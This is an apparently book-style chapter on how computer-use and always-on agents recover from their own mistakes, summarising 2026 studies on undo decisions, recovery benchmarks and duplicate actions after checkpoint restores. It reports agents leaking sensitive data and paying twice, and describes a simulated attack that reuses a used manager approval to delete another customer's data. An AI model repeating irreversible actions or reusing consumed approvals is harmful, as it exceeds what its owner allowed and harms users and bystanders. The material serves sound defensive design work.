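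*Always-On Agents* recommends linking each external effect to the records that justified it. If the shop discovers that a price list was out of date, the agent could use these links to find the four quotes it had based on that list. Without them, somebody would have to reread a week of sent mail.

### When to undo without asking

An agent that notices its own mistake can reasonably undo it at once if the mistake is clear, the undo restores the exact earlier state, and nobody else has seen or changed anything. For example, it can move a file back from the wrong private folder. In other cases, the undo is a new action with its own effects, which the agent has to weigh against the harm of waiting.

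Suppose the agent has invited twelve people to a meeting at the wrong time, three weeks from now. Cancelling immediately would send everyone a second notification, and the corrected invitation would be a third. Waiting an hour for the owner to confirm the right time would do very little harm, and the agent could then fix the mistake with a single update. If the meeting were due to start in 20 minutes, the agent should cancel it immediately, because people may already be on their way.

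If a colleague has edited a shared file since the agent did, the agent should undo only its own edit or let the people involved decide.

A leak is more urgent. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which an agent has posted a link to sensitive employee information in a public Slack channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access to the file, shares it in the right channel and tells the people concerned about the error. Deleting the message without asking is clearly right, since more colleagues could open the file while the link stays up. The later steps are less urgent. The owner may want to choose how to tell employees that others might have seen their details, and a hasty announcement could send people looking for the file.

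### What people want from a recovery

Li and colleagues studied how people judge such repairs. They used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills explained their preferences between pairs of plans, and the researchers turned these explanations into eight qualities, such as speed, thoroughness and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people then rated 1,130 pairs of plans on these qualities and chose the plan in each pair that they would want the agent to carry out.

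People preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans. With the other ratings held constant, one more point for speed on a five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%, and one more point for focus raised them by 28%. One more point for thoroughness lowered them by about 27%. Communication and respect for the user's choices made no reliable difference overall, but they mattered more in scenarios about mental health support and about who gets access to a system. Communication mattered less in scenarios about social media.

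These results support fixing the urgent part first and keeping the repair small, but they only weakly support letting an agent undo things without asking. The raters imagined themselves as the person harmed, so nobody judged the plans from the position of a colleague whose later work a rollback might erase, and a plan's side effects did not reliably affect their choices. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.15). An owner's instructions are therefore a better guide than an average preference.

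The researchers also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent starts on a Linux desktop after something has gone wrong and has 15 or 50 steps to repair it. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with two versions that each wrote ten plans and picked one. The first version used the list of qualities to pick, and the second used a small model trained on the 1,130 judgments. The researchers had people choose between videos of the repairs, and estimated from those choices that the version with the trained model would beat the plain agent 67% of the time and the version with the list would beat it 61% of the time.

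Considering several repairs before starting one therefore seems worthwhile. The percentages measure which repair people preferred, not how often the harm was fully undone. Agents in BackBench also start out knowing that harm has occurred. This removes a large part of the problem, because an agent that doesn't notice that it used the wrong Slack channel never starts a repair.

### How well agents find their way back

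In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate a desktop can return to an earlier state by themselves. They took runs in which an agent had completed a task and kept those that succeeded again in three replays. They stopped each run at some point, had a model push it off course, and let the agent continue. After the recovery, they replayed the rest of the original actions to check for hidden differences. A recovery counted as a success only if the task still succeeded and the screen matched the earlier one.

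Agents rarely returned to the earlier state when left to continue as usual. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest of the open models tested, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Explicitly telling the agents to return to that state, and describing it, raised success by an average of 17.86 percentage points. The agents could sometimes go back but didn't try unprompted. An owner's standing instructions should therefore include what to do after a mistake, such as "stop, put back what you changed, and check it before you continue".

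Adding a recovery step to complete tasks changed the results much less:

| Agent | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The two models that were worst at recovering did slightly worse with the extra step, which fits what Bang and colleagues saw in individual cases. One agent, working in an imperfectly restored presentation, clicked the alignment button because the cursor was already over it, without first selecting the text. Another acted as if a font menu were still open when a terminal window had covered it. Newer models probably recover better, but an agent that wrongly treats the earlier state as restored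 can still make things worse.

Restoring an earlier state exactly helped more clearly. On 83 tasks that EvoCUA had failed, the researchers used its saved actions to rebuild an earlier point in the run. Continuing from there succeeded more often than starting over, particularly when the agent had only one or two attempts. If a saved copy of a file exists and nobody else has changed the file, the software should restore it directly instead of having the agent undo its changes by clicking.

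TaskVM also provides a restore command. In tests on 36 tasks, it restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it. Two ordinary agents without a restore command never succeeded, one in three such trials and the other in five, so the comparison mainly shows the value of having the command. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler of the two agents.

In a study with 37 people, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with a chat window. Eleven used rollback in TaskVM, compared with two in the chat version. However, their own corrections had the right final result in 18 of 35 scored cases in each version. The participants watched recorded runs, so the study can't show whether TaskVM would have helped more with a live agent. It does suggest that a good undo screen can make people feel more in control without making their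 corrections more accurate.

### Restoring an agent without repeating its actions

Software that runs agents often saves *checkpoints*, records of the agent's state that allow it to resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier point but leaves the rest of the world as it is. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, has a separate category, "agent-reversible", for effects where the software can restore the agent's own state but what the agent did may already be visible to others.

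The agent may then do the same thing twice. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob:

1. The agent makes up a unique reference number, and the bank completes the transfer.
2. The agent crashes while asking Bob's service for a receipt.
3. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid.
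4. The agent sends the $500 again, with a new reference number.
5. The bank sees an unfamiliar number and treats the transfer as a new one. Bob has $1,000.

Banks and shops use reference numbers to prevent duplicate payments. An ordinary program that retries a payment sends the same number again, so the bank recognizes the duplicate, but a language model writes the request again from scratch and may change the number. In a simulation with a coding agent and a mock bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that were restored and in none of the ten that were not. Bob could also deliberately cause the crash that leads to a restore.

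Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also bring back an approval it has already used. If the checkpoint was saved just after the owner approved an action, the restored agent still holds the approval and has no record of using it. In two simulated attempts, Zheng and colleagues deleted a different customer's data by reusing a manager's approval. The attempts failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals. Software can also act on one approval several times without a restore. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) had several processes pick up the same approved action at once, and in 36 of 40 test settings every process carried it out. A check in shared storage fixed this by letting only the first process proceed.

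Even without a checkpoint, a lost confirmation can cause a duplicate action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 business tasks in which the action succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. Of the runs they could complete normally, they finished 46.7% correctly after losing the confirmation. Simply trying again produced a duplicate in 53.3% of trials. The main tests used two small models, but tests with newer commercial models showed a similar gap.

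Attaching a fixed reference number reduced duplicates only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services checked for one. Those three produced no duplicates. An agent therefore has to know whether a given shop or bank recognizes repeated requests, and should assume it doesn't if nobody has tested this.

*ACRFence* proposes keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's checkpoint. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent had already paid Bob and tried to pay him again, it would get the old receipt instead of making a new payment. If it tried to pay another person, the software would stop it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built this, and the second model could misjudge whether two requests mean the same thing.

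The repair shop can get much of the protection with a simpler rule. After any crash, restore or missing confirmation, the agent should check the store's order history, the bank statement or the sent-mail folder before it orders, pays or writes again. If the earlier attempt is there, it should continue from that attempt. If the records are unclear, perhaps because the bank takes a day to show a payment, the agent should wait or ask the owner, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a second one.
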